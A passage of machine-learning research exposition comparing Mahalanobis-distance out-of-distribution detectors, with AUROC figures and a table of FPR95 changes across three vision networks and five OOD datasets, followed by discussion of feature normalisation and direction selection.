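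Distance-based detectors needed class structure to detect similar objects, though not to detect house numbers. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* measured distance from a single overall Gaussian and obtained an AUROC of only 52.9% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Kamoi and Kobayashi had also used a single mean but obtained 93.9% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as OOD data.

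*Mahalanobis++* allows a finer comparison because it reports both distances on the same normalised features. The table shows how many points the subtraction added to FPR95, so a positive number means it made detection worse.

| OOD data | ConvNeXtV2-B | SwinV2-B | DeiT3-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | +2.3 | +3.1 | −0.5 |
| SSB-Hard | +4.7 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| OpenImage-O | +3.5 | +6.0 | +1.5 |
| iNaturalist | +0.9 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
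| Textures | +5.6 | +8.1 | +0.5 |

For two of the three networks, the subtraction did the most harm on Textures, where the channel ranges also did relatively badly. For DeiT3-B, it helped slightly on the two near-OOD sets and hurt on the other three. The pattern fits the objection, since textures may differ from photographs of objects along directions that all object classes share. It isn't a general rule, because the comparison covers only three networks and the far-OOD gains in the ResNet-18 results contradict it.

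The objection doesn't rule out every improvement based on ID data. Normalising feature length corrects a poor fit to the ID features, and restoring the standard deviation over the grid recovers lost information. Neither requires deciding which directions are irrelevant. The objection does apply to selecting directions, and it is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that components chosen for one OOD dataset did not transfer to others.

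Some methods avoid this problem by using knowledge from outside the in-distribution data. For example, Zhang and Ranganath chose scenery as the nuisance, and Anthony and colleagues based their projection on colour labels.
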